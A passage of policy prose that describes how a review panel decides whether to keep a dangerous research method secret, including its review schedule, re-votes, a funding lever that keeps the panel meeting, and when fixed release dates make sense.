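If a reviewer shows in the second step that the result isn't dangerous, the team no longer has a reason to keep it secret and can publish it or seek ordinary peer review. If the reviewers think the danger is real but the theory fails the pilot, the panel may still want to keep some details private, since parts of a failed method can still be useful.

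The panel should review whether to keep the result secret three months after first agreeing to do so, and then every six months. Google's circuits stayed secret for only two months, so a first review after a year could easily come too late. At each review, the panel asks whether anyone else has published the idea, whether the people who need to prepare have what they need, and whether the evidence of danger has held up. A leak or an independent discovery should prompt an earlier review.

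To keep the method secret, the panel has to vote again and record its reasons. If it fails to meet, the funder's payments stop until it does, which gives both sides a reason to hold the meeting. A missed meeting should not automatically make the method public, because the method may still be dangerous. A fixed release date like the one Keim suggested makes sense when the danger has a known remedy, such as a software fix or an antitoxin, and people can estimate how long the remedy will take. If nobody knows of a remedy for the danger from the team's method, the panel can set only the date of its next review.
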